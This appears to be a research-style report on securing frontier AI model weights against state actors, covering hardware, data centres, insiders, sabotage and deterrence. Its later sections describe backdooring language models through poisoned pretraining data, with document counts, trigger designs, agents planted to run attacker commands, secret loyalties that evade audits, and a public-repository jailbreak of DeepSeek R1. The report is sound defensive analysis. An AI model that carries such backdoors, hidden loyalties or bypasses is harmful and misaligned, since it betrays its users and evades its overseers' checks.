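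Using several suppliers helps only if an attacker has to defeat all of them. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. If traffic passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, the attacker needs both, and the chance that the traffic is exposed falls to 1%. But if the developer runs the same model on two brands of AI chip, either brand could expose the weights, and the chance of that rises to 19%. Developers also have little choice of AI chips, because Nvidia has about 92% of the market, according to *CloakLM*.

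Tamper protection makes it harder to physically alter hardware unnoticed. A sealed case can contain sensors that detect an intrusion and erase the keys. Thiergart and colleagues want such protection to cover the parts of an AI chip that calculate with unencrypted weights as well as the part that stores keys. They also want chip makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture, because a backdoor added at that stage can bypass every later defence.

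Recommended defences include buying from vetted manufacturers and extending security requirements to suppliers' own suppliers. The US government has a programme that lists trusted chip factories, but private companies can use it only when they work on government contracts.

### Walls, doors and cooling

Chip makers leave defence against physical attacks to the building's owner, so the building has to keep side channels, such as radio emissions and changes in power use, from leaking information. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly protected against such leaks. Outside researchers find this hard to check because the chip designs are secret.

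Barbaza and colleagues cite many studies that extracted information about neural networks from power use or radio emissions, generally when the attacker had possession of the device. Reading a frontier model's weights through a data-centre wall, amid the noise of thousands of chips, would be much harder. Encryption keys are again a more realistic target.

The draft SL5 standard would put shielding around both the whole protected area and each rack that handles the most sensitive weights. The rack shielding would weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion. The protected area would have continuous walls, floor and ceiling, usually no windows, and equipment to hide changes in power use. Shielding a data centre is difficult because every cooling pipe and power cable has to pass through the shield without creating a gap. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how much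 rack shielding is necessary.

They would also have entrances with two interlocking doors, so that nobody could slip in behind an employee, and at least two approved people would have to be present. Intrusion alarms would bring a response within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the sensitive material. Even five minutes could be too long, since Goodin describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. The draft therefore calls for fences and other outer barriers that could expose an intruder sooner. It also requires a vetted employee to escort every visiting technician, which may matter as much as the doors because large clusters need frequent repairs.

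Power and cooling equipment needs protection too, because the companies that maintain it often want remote access, which can give an intruder a way in. In 2013 criminals used login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter the network of the US retailer Target, then took about 40 million customers' payment card details. A data-centre operator can keep the industrial controls on a separate network from the training cluster and allow remote maintenance only when staff have approved it. These measures would not stop a contractor from damaging the cooling itself. Thiergart and colleagues list the separation of power, cooling and fire protection between sites as an open question.

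### Data centres in other countries

Some of the largest new data centres are going up far from their developers' home countries, partly because power and building permits are limited at home. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. IAPS warns that sites outside the West will be especially vulnerable to attack.

A host government can gain access without breaking in, by licensing the guards, ordering the operator to admit its staff or inspecting equipment at the border. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access under government orders as one way to install a device like theirs. Such access could defeat several layers of security at once, including those that usually protect confidential computing from physical attack.

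The risk depends on who owns the weights. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and US surveillance law can compel communications and computing companies to help collect foreigners' data. A European developer that rents servers in Virginia therefore has to consider whether it can trust the US government as well as the operator. Chinese developers can face the same problem abroad. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train models on rented Nvidia chips, which meant their company had to trust a foreign data centre.

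Developers can reduce the risk by keeping unreleased models and the most sensitive research at home, and using foreign sites for models whose loss would matter less. Keeping the decryption keys at home gives only limited protection, because a machine abroad must decrypt the weights before it can use them.

### What has to start years ahead

A developer can list its approved processors, escort technicians and separate the cooling controls without waiting for a new chip or building. Other measures depend on decisions that are hard to reverse.

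| Measure | Why it takes years |
|---|---|
| AI chips that protect weights without relying on the host processor | The chip maker has to include the features before it completes the design |
| Server processors with stronger memory encryption | Updates cannot add it to existing processors |
| Shielding and sealed perimeters | Builders have to plan the walls, power and cooling around them |
| Vetted hardware suppliers | The checks have to reach several levels of subcontractors |
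| A site in a suitable country | The developer needs land, power and permits before building |

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. A company that waited for evidence of a serious theft before ordering better chips or shielded buildings would miss that target. Even a company that starts early may not get the chips in time. Thiergart and colleagues list the timely availability of AI chips that meet their requirements as an open question.

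## How can a developer guard against staff working for a state?

More secure hardware and buildings do little against someone the developer has authorised to use the system. An insider does not need a zero-day, already knows where the valuable files are and can collect them while appearing to do ordinary work. The SL2 benchmark is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

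Algorithmic secrets are especially exposed because an employee can memorise them. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted saw human intelligence (gathering information from people) as the most pressing threat to such secrets, and they worried about careless staff as well as disloyal ones. An intelligence officer posing as a fellow researcher at a conference can learn a lot from someone who never realises it.

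### How a state gets an insider

The simplest way for a state to recruit an employee is to pay them. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had received a luxury watch and $300,000, and had looked up information about the Saudi government's critics. Ideology can also motivate people to spy without payment. Ana Montes, an American defence intelligence analyst whose case Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, spied for Cuba for about 17 years, mainly because she opposed US policy in Latin America.

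Other insiders act under pressure. A recruiter may ask for a small improper favour, then threaten to expose it unless the employee does more. A state can also threaten an employee's relatives, which is easiest when the relatives live in its territory.

A state can train its own agent and get that person hired. RAND's experts estimated that a top-priority operation would have more than an 80% chance of doing this at an average technology company. Hackers can also take over an honest employee's account, so the company sees only a trusted colleague's login. Many measures against disloyal staff therefore also help against stolen passwords.

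### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has placed many programmers in remote jobs under false names. Christina Chapman, an American, kept their company laptops at her home in Arizona so the programmers appeared to be working in the United States. According to US prosecutors, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, reached 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

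The workers' main purpose is to earn money for their government, but some have also taken data. In June 2025 US prosecutors said that one had accessed export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

KnowBe4, a security-training company, hired one of these workers in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing because the applicant had stolen a real American's identity. KnowBe4 noticed only when the new employee's laptop started loading malicious software, and it reported no loss of data. A records check can confirm that a named person has a clean history, but somebody still has to meet the applicant to confirm that they are that person.

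AI has made the deception easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep jobs at large American technology companies, including some who could not have done the jobs without it.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not involve model weights.

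During those months, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and began setting up his own, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about his connection to either company, and that an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was in the office while he was in China, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

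According to the 2024 indictment, Google found the uploads in late December 2023, about 19 months after the first one, after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Earlier that month, Google had questioned him about a more recent upload without discovering the older ones.

At his trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that being a bad employee was not a crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended his actions to benefit a foreign government or knew that they would.

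In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions. Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. But Ding applied in late 2023, and the judge found too little evidence that he intended to help China when he copied the files. There was also no indication that his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

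The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for what Ding had done.

### Which cases prove work for a state?

The FBI had called Ding's conviction the first for economic espionage involving AI. That conviction no longer stands, and no other is publicly known. The clearest proof of state involvement comes from other industries.

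| Defendant | What the court established | Link to a state | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yanjun Xu, Chinese intelligence officer | Economic espionage against aviation companies | Proven | 20 years |
| Xiaoqing Zheng, engineer at General Electric | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage | Proven for the conspiracy; acquitted on four other counts, no verdict on seven | 2 years |
| Ahmad Abouammo, manager at Twitter | Acting as a Saudi agent | Proven | 3½ years |
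| Linwei Ding, engineer at Google | Theft of AI trade secrets | Not proven | 1 year less a day |
| Chenguang Gong, engineer at a defence supplier | Theft of missile-detection technology | Not part of the conviction | 3 years 10 months |

UPI's *Ex-GE employee sentenced for stealing trade secrets for China* (2023) describes the first two cases, and the Justice Department announced Gong's sentence. Sentence length is a poor guide to whether a state was involved. Gong, convicted of a single count of theft, received a sentence almost four times as long as Ding's.

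Some alleged insider thefts at AI developers involve only a rival company. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied secrets about Grok shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. The suit did not accuse him of working for a government.

An employee's motive for stealing secrets makes little difference to a company's defences, because the same controls could stop a spy or someone who wants to start their own company. Motive matters much more for estimating how often states recruit AI staff. The public cases show that employees can take valuable secrets unnoticed, but they give little evidence of how many work for a state.

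### How many people should have access to the weights?

RAND's experts disagreed about whether a developer has to cut the number of people with access to the low tens. If, for illustration, each person with access had a one in 1,000 chance of being a state's agent, independently of the others, the chance of having at least one agent would be about 2% in a group of 20 and about 63% in a group of 1,000.

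| People with access | Chance of at least one agent | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 0.04% |
| 300 | 26% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

This favours the experts who wanted deep cuts, but it probably overstates the benefit, because states do not recruit at random. If only 30 people could reach the weights, a state would concentrate on recruiting them. These people could also end up approving requests from hundreds of colleagues without having time to read them.

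With the copy-resistant interfaces that RAND recommends, a developer could let 1,000 researchers run experiments while keeping the number of people who can copy the model weights in the low tens. That number has to include the engineers who maintain the interface and the administrators of the machines it runs on, who are easy to forget.

If two people must approve any copying, a state needs two agents, or one agent and a careless colleague. The last column of the table shows the value of this rule. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of the two to be a custodian from the most thoroughly vetted group. They suggest splitting a cryptographic secret between the two people so that neither can act alone. US government guidance that they build on also recommends rotating the pairs, which makes it harder for two people to plan a theft together.

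### Dividing up what people know

The main protection for algorithmic secrets is to divide knowledge into compartments, because two-person approval can't stop someone from remembering an idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the divisions stricter at each of their five security levels. At the second, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. The third adds formal lists of who belongs to each compartment. At the fourth, the operating system stops even a privileged user in one compartment from reading files in another. An agent who got hired would then learn about one area of research instead of all of them.

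Compartments might have reduced Google's losses considerably. Ding worked on software for GPUs, one type of AI chip, but he also took documents about the chips that Google designs itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest "canary traps", in which a company plants false details so that a leak reveals its source. Researchers may dislike this, because they could waste time on an idea that their employer invented to mislead a spy.

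### Five levels of vetting

Thiergart and colleagues propose assigning every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to the most sensitive models and critical infrastructure. Everyone would fill in a detailed background form based on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

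| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, starting with ordinary office access | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| 3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Giving notice of travel; two-person approval |
| 5, including custodians of the weights | The same interviews; intensive monitoring | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

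Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is "inherently limited" and may not be good enough for SL5. A company can search public records and interview an applicant's former colleagues, but it can't consult intelligence files. Thiergart's team has not settled how to check foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois allow. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes personnel security in a proposed national programme. Government clearance would be an improvement but no guarantee, since Montes had been cleared, as had Joshua Schulte, who leaked the CIA's hacking tools.

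### Monitoring and departures

Vetting will miss some people, so a developer also has to watch how staff use their access. RAND's benchmark introduces an insider-threat programme at SL3 and occasional tests of employees' integrity at SL4. Warning signs include an unusual number of downloads, or a badge that opens an office door while its owner is logged in from another country. Problems at work can also precede a theft, so the programme needs managers and personnel staff as well as security engineers.

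False alarms limit what monitoring can do. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, one of whom is an agent, and its system flags 90% of agents and 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 20 honest people and probably the agent. An alert therefore justifies a closer look, but it is very weak grounds for accusing anyone.

John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, said some smaller companies he advised had not thought about insider threats at all, according to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). He recommended that companies start by listing their secrets and who can access them, which costs little.

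The risk rises when someone decides to leave. Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. When someone resigns, a developer can remove their access at once, review their activity over the previous year or two and remind them what they must keep secret, but it can't erase what they remember. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some British staff to stay away from competitors for up to a year, by which time some of their knowledge is out of date. California bans most such agreements, so developers there have to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements.

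### Suspicion by nationality

Rules meant to stop foreign intelligence services can cast suspicion on everyone from the countries concerned. The US Justice Department began its China Initiative against economic espionage in 2018 and charged dozens of academics and professionals. According to UPI, prosecutors later dropped some of the cases, and the department closed the programme in 2022 after criticism that it was biased. In one case, a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of fraud. The judge concluded that Hu had been caught out by confusing rules and had not tried to deceive the government, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021).

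American developers would struggle without foreign researchers. MacroPolo, a US think tank, estimated that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. A company can lose staff even over its statements about China. The physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's statements about China were a large part of the reason.

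Nationality is also a poor way to find spies. Montes, Schulte and Chapman were Americans, and a rule against Chinese citizens would have missed all three while excluding thousands of honest researchers. The best argument for considering nationality is that a state can more easily threaten relatives who live under its control. But a developer can ask every employee in a sensitive job about close family and financial interests abroad, whatever their nationality. It should also help employees who report pressure, because someone who expects to lose their job for reporting a threat will probably hide it.

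These questions will still burden immigrants more than other staff. A developer can limit the harm by reserving the strictest checks for the few people who can copy weights or enter the most sensitive compartments, so that most researchers never face them.

Chinese developers face the same problem. The CIA has published recruitment videos in Mandarin, and in 2025 the US technology site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Travel limits make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to meet researchers, but may also drive away people who value their freedom.

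### Room for whistleblowers

Dividing up knowledge and monitoring staff can also help a company hide its own misconduct. An employee who sees only part of the work may not know enough to recognise a danger, and the tools that identify spies who leak information can also identify someone who has warned a journalist. Much of what the public knows about NSA hacking came from Edward Snowden, whom some consider a whistleblower and others a traitor.

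Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat whistleblower protection as a basic security measure and introduce it at the second of their five levels. Staff who can report a problem safely have less reason to take documents to the press. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report them internally. It also protects those employees if they go to the authorities. Internal reporting works best if the person who receives a report is cleared to see secrets from every compartment and does not answer to the managers it concerns.

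## Could a state sabotage a model instead of stealing it?

An insider or hacker with access to the training data or code can damage a model without copying anything. A state might prefer sabotage to theft if it wants to hold a rival back, or if it expects the rival's government and armed forces to rely on the model.

| Aim | Access needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hidden behaviour | None inside the company if the attacker poisons public web pages; an insider or intruder for private data or the weights | Low in ordinary testing |
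| Quietly degrade a training run | The training code, data or cluster | High for serious damage, low for a small slowdown |
| Halt training | Power or cooling controls, or weapons that can reach the site | Almost certain, though the victim may not know who did it |

*AI Integrity*, a report for IAPS by Banerjee and Aarne (2026), describes poisoned training data as the main way to plant hidden behaviour. Anyone can put text on the public web, but an outsider can't control whether it gets through the developer's filters. Poisoning the private data used later in training usually requires inside access, which also lets the attacker study the filters first.

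Severe degradation is easy to notice because developers track a model's errors throughout training. A small slowdown could pass for the hardware trouble that large clusters have every day, but a hidden bug that makes a 100-day run 5% slower sets the developer back only five days. Banerjee suspects that successful sabotage operations other than Stuxnet have stayed secret, since neither side has much reason to publicise them.

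Sabotage that halts training is obvious at once. If the checkpoints survive, the developer loses only the work done since the last one, but replacing a destroyed power or cooling system could take months. War has already damaged data centres. In March 2026 Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. These were commercial cloud sites, and there is no public evidence that anyone was training an advanced model there.

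### How much poisoned data is enough?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in the largest experiment of its kind at the time. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

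The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes, and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents taught the models a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise.

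At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, while 100 were not. The backdoor worked about equally well in the largest and smallest models, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' data. Earlier work had assumed a share of 0.1%, which would have been about 600 times as much.

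This is good evidence that extra clean data does not dilute a simple backdoor, but it does not show that 250 documents could plant a dangerous one in a frontier model. Kimi K3 has about 215 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant or agent. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also left open whether more complex behaviour would require more poisoned documents.

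### From gibberish to harmful commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) answered part of this question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train the models as agents. When the trigger appeared, a successfully backdoored agent issued a command to download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

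When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's request. When the trigger was a rare string instead, the largest model issued the command on only 10.5% of prompts. The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they did as well as clean models on capability tests, so those tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

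The attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack did. The 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, though this result came from a single training run. Hu and colleagues planted only a fixed command and did not show that poisoning could teach an agent to adapt its attack to each victim, such as by writing a different subtle flaw into each program.

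An outsider also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with comments on public web pages. Most pages had no comment section, and standard filters removed most of the pages that did. The paper estimated that an attempt on a given page had about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. Dividing the document counts by that rate gives roughly the number of attempts needed.

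| Poisoned documents | Result in tests | Web pages to attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters | About 190,000 |
| 2,500 | Harmful command on 1.4% of prompts (rare trigger, 4 billion parameters) | About 1.9 million |
| 500,000 | Harmful command on 10.5% of prompts with a rare trigger, 92.7% with an ordinary one | About 385 million |

A state could probably manage the first two with automated accounts, but the third would be hard to do unnoticed. An insider who can write to the company's data store can avoid the problem.

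The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that they were. But when Graf and colleagues planted a mild preference for one company over another, larger models kept less of it after post-training. Neither study tested models above 4 billion parameters, so the trend for frontier models is unknown.

The best-known real case involves a single security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator. According to Banerjee and Aarne, Pliny placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users bypass the model's safety training. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders can't easily confirm that the text was the cause.

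A more ambitious attacker might want a model that favours a particular state or person without being told to, which researchers call a secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained narrow secret loyalties into models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and audits that examined only the models' answers failed to detect them. Banerjee and Aarne thought the most severe long-term threat was a broader loyalty, in which a model schemes for its sponsor in many situations, but that current models lacked the ability to do this.

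### Can a developer find a backdoor?

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested detection methods on about 800 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, that the researchers had backdoored. The defender had the weights and knew which harmful behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy of the model. Three automated search methods never found a trigger. A simpler method, which tried about 24,000 candidates one by one, found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included it among the candidates. A real trigger could be any three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, giving a million billion possible combinations.

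A scanner that Microsoft researchers published in 2026 does not need such a list. It samples a model's output, which may repeat some of the poison if the model has memorised it. In one set of tests, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the sampling step alone on a different backdoor, and only one of 512 outputs was related to that backdoor.

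Detecting a backdoor as it activates seems easier. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used patterns inside two small models to separate prompts with a trigger from normal ones almost perfectly, although the researchers already knew the triggers. An attacker who knows which detector a developer uses might also train the backdoor to avoid it.

If the model is an agent, a developer can monitor its actions instead. A backdoored agent has to issue a harmful command before it can do damage, whatever the trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking commands before they run, confining agents to isolated machines and asking a person to approve risky steps. These measures would work less well against a model that gives subtly bad advice.

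### Defences against an attack that travels inward

Limits on outgoing data don't prevent poisoning, because the harmful text enters the company from outside. An air gap doesn't prevent it either, since the developer has to bring training data across it.

Under the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, all outside data would stay in a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, until automated screening had cleared it. Staff would review the flagged data, or at least a sample of it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best current methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and list reliable detection as an open question.

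Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if 250 documents are enough to poison a model and a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to submit 250,000. That is a thousand times as much work, but the documents would still make up only about 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. A stricter filter also throws away good data. If it wrongly rejected 1% of clean text, it would discard a trillion tokens.

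Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from unnatural poison such as gibberish, so it might well have defeated the 250-document attack. But about two-thirds of false claims written in normal prose survived the process.

Other measures protect data and weights inside the company. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can silently alter, two-person approval for changes to datasets, and a log of every change. They also suggest planting known bad samples to check that the filters still work. A developer can compute and sign a hash of a finished checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight. Comparing this hash with that of the model in use would reveal a swap. Signed code stops an intruder from running an altered training program, but the genuine program will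 still train the model on poisoned data.

Training is harder to check because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare against. A developer could make runs reproducible, then repeat part of one from a saved checkpoint with the same data and settings. A different result would suggest tampering or a fault. Exact repetition is difficult, however, because thousands of chips may add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Saving the weights at every step would also be impractical, since 100,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 would fill 560 petabytes at 16 bits per weight. Nor would a rerun reveal poisoned data, because it would use the same data and reproduce the backdoor.

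Clean checkpoints let a developer find out roughly when a model's behaviour changed and restart training from before that point. This works well if an attacker changed the weights or code late in training. If the poisoned data was spread through the pretraining data, the only clean checkpoints may be very early ones, and going back to them would mean repeating most of the run.

### Would the threat of sabotage deter states?

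In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. A state that built AI far beyond human ability could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and finally, if necessary, by bombing data centres. This threat should deter each side from building such an AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. To keep it stable, they propose that states agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside.

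Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, objects that it is unclear whether mutual sabotage is a prediction or a recommendation. Historical precedents support only part of the prediction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and US operations against the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These cases show that states will sabotage a rival's dangerous technology, but Iran and North Korea both continued their programmes.

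Deterrence also needs a red line that both sides can recognise. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects the resulting burst of progress to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a US nonprofit that favours halting the development of such AI, replies that automation increases gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line. By the time a rival was sure, it might be too late to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that states cannot see each other's progress well enough, so a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

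Even a well-timed attack may only delay the project. MIRI points out that developers can return to an earlier checkpoint, and that computing power is spread over many sites and types of hardware. In war games that its analyst had seen, American and Chinese teams slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but neither side stopped. This evidence comes from a small number of games rather than real operations. If sabotage can't stop a project, a state that wants to deter one has to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which increases the danger of war.

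In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics and still argue that, with the right stabilising measures, states could turn the impulse to sabotage into a working deterrent.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. If a developer reached SL5, rival states could therefore become more likely to consider bombing it. Leaving the systems weak would still be unwise, because criminals and thieves could exploit the same weaknesses.

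The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national deterrence strategy as the top priority in AI security. Their aim, unlike MAIM's, was to discourage other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. That kind of deterrence is compatible with strong defences, but the government has to be able to identify the attacker, which is especially hard when the attack consists of a few hundred anonymous documents.

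## Which investments should come first, and which need governments?

A company can't threaten a foreign state with sanctions, so it has to leave deterrence to its government. It can at least start on most of the other measures that experts recommend. The best first steps, such as deleting spare copies of the weights, take only months and make nearly every attack harder. But a developer that may one day need protection from the most capable states has to order secure buildings and chips at the same time, because they take years to deliver.

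### Five lists of priorities

RAND (2024) named seven measures that leading developers should take immediately. It judged that all seven were feasible within a year and that none was in wide use. Four other groups have since published their own priorities.

| List | Main priorities | Who would act | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Fewer, centrally controlled copies of the weights; fewer people with access; interfaces that resist copying; attack tests by outsiders; several layers of defence; insider-threat programmes; confidential computing | Developers | Expert opinion, plus known attacks on other organisations |
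| Nevo | A national programme for secure hardware, software, staff and buildings, with attack tests and counter-intelligence | The US government, with companies | Expert opinion and analogy with other protected industries |
| IAPS | A data-centre security standard; research funding; sharing of incidents and near misses; supply chains outside China | Western governments | Input from 21 experts, plus known Chinese intrusions |
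| Thiergart and colleagues | Buildings, hardware and trained organisations that take years to prepare | Developers, with possible government help on vetting | Workshops and analogy with classified sites |
| Gekker and colleagues | Deterrence; sharing of threats and incidents; limits on what AI agents may do; confidential computing | Governments and companies | Rankings by experts |

All five lists include more secure hardware, and all except IAPS's include protection against disloyal staff. RAND, Nevo and Gekker's team recommend tests by skilled attackers. Nevo, IAPS and Gekker's team want companies and governments to share more information about threats.

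This agreement is weaker support than five independent opinions would be, because Sella Nevo co-wrote three of the lists and Asher Brass-Gershovich co-wrote two. Several contributors to Gekker's study also helped with the draft SL5 standard. Some of these experts also have a commercial interest. Gekker works for Irregular, which sells attack tests and security assessments to AI developers, and his study recommends more of both. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had biased the methods or recommendations.

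Nobody has quantified how much any of these measures lowers the chance that a state steals a model. The quick measures have the best evidence, because intruders have repeatedly succeeded where they were missing. Russia's SVR, for example, got into a Microsoft test account that lacked multifactor login. The case for the most expensive measures relies more on analogy. Thiergart and colleagues adapt US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, while Nevo cites the screening of workers in the nuclear industry.

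The lists conflict in places. RAND thought in 2024 that developers could adopt confidential computing within a year, but Thiergart's team found that current chips fall short of SL5 and that better ones will take years. Both can be right if developers turn on the protection their chips already have while waiting for better ones. The disagreement about staff is sharper. RAND wants fewer people to have access to the weights, whereas Gekker and colleagues warn that very strict rules can slow research, drive away talented staff and leave a company dependent on a few individuals.

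Gekker's study also shows that the most important measures are rarely the easiest. Fourteen workshop participants scored each measure's importance, and seven other experts estimated its difficulty. The study then calculated each measure's cost-effectiveness from its importance, the effort required and how much others were already doing. Only two measures ranked in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness: sharing information about threats and incidents, and managing the risks of AI agents.

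An online collection of trusted security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. It would be cheap and could help thousands of small organisations, but it would barely slow an OC5 operation. The importance ranking is therefore more useful to a developer worried about states, though with so few participants, a difference of one or two places means little. Even the top place is uncertain, because the summary table ranks deterrence first for importance while the chapter on deterrence ranks it tenth.

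### What takes months and what takes years

The measures fall into three rough groups according to how long they take.

| Time needed | Measures | Attackers they mainly hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Months | Fewer copies of the weights, hardware login keys, interfaces that resist copying | Criminals and ordinary insiders (OC3), and OC4 groups that rely on easy routes |
| One to two years | Restricted clusters, a full insider-threat programme | Insiders and most OC4 operations |
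| Several years | Shielded buildings, better-protected chips, thoroughly vetted staff | The strongest OC4 operations and some OC5 operations |

Finding and deleting spare copies of the weights should come first, because a developer can't protect a copy it has forgotten. Having fewer copies also makes later measures cheaper. Suppose a company keeps weights in 40 places and securing each one would cost $50 million. Securing all of them would cost $2 billion, but cutting the number to four first would reduce that to $200 million.

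Hardware login keys are a good second step. A stolen password is useless without the physical key, and issuing keys to every employee is a fairly small project. Interfaces that make models hard to copy take more engineering, but a developer can start with a basic version for its most valuable model and extend it later.

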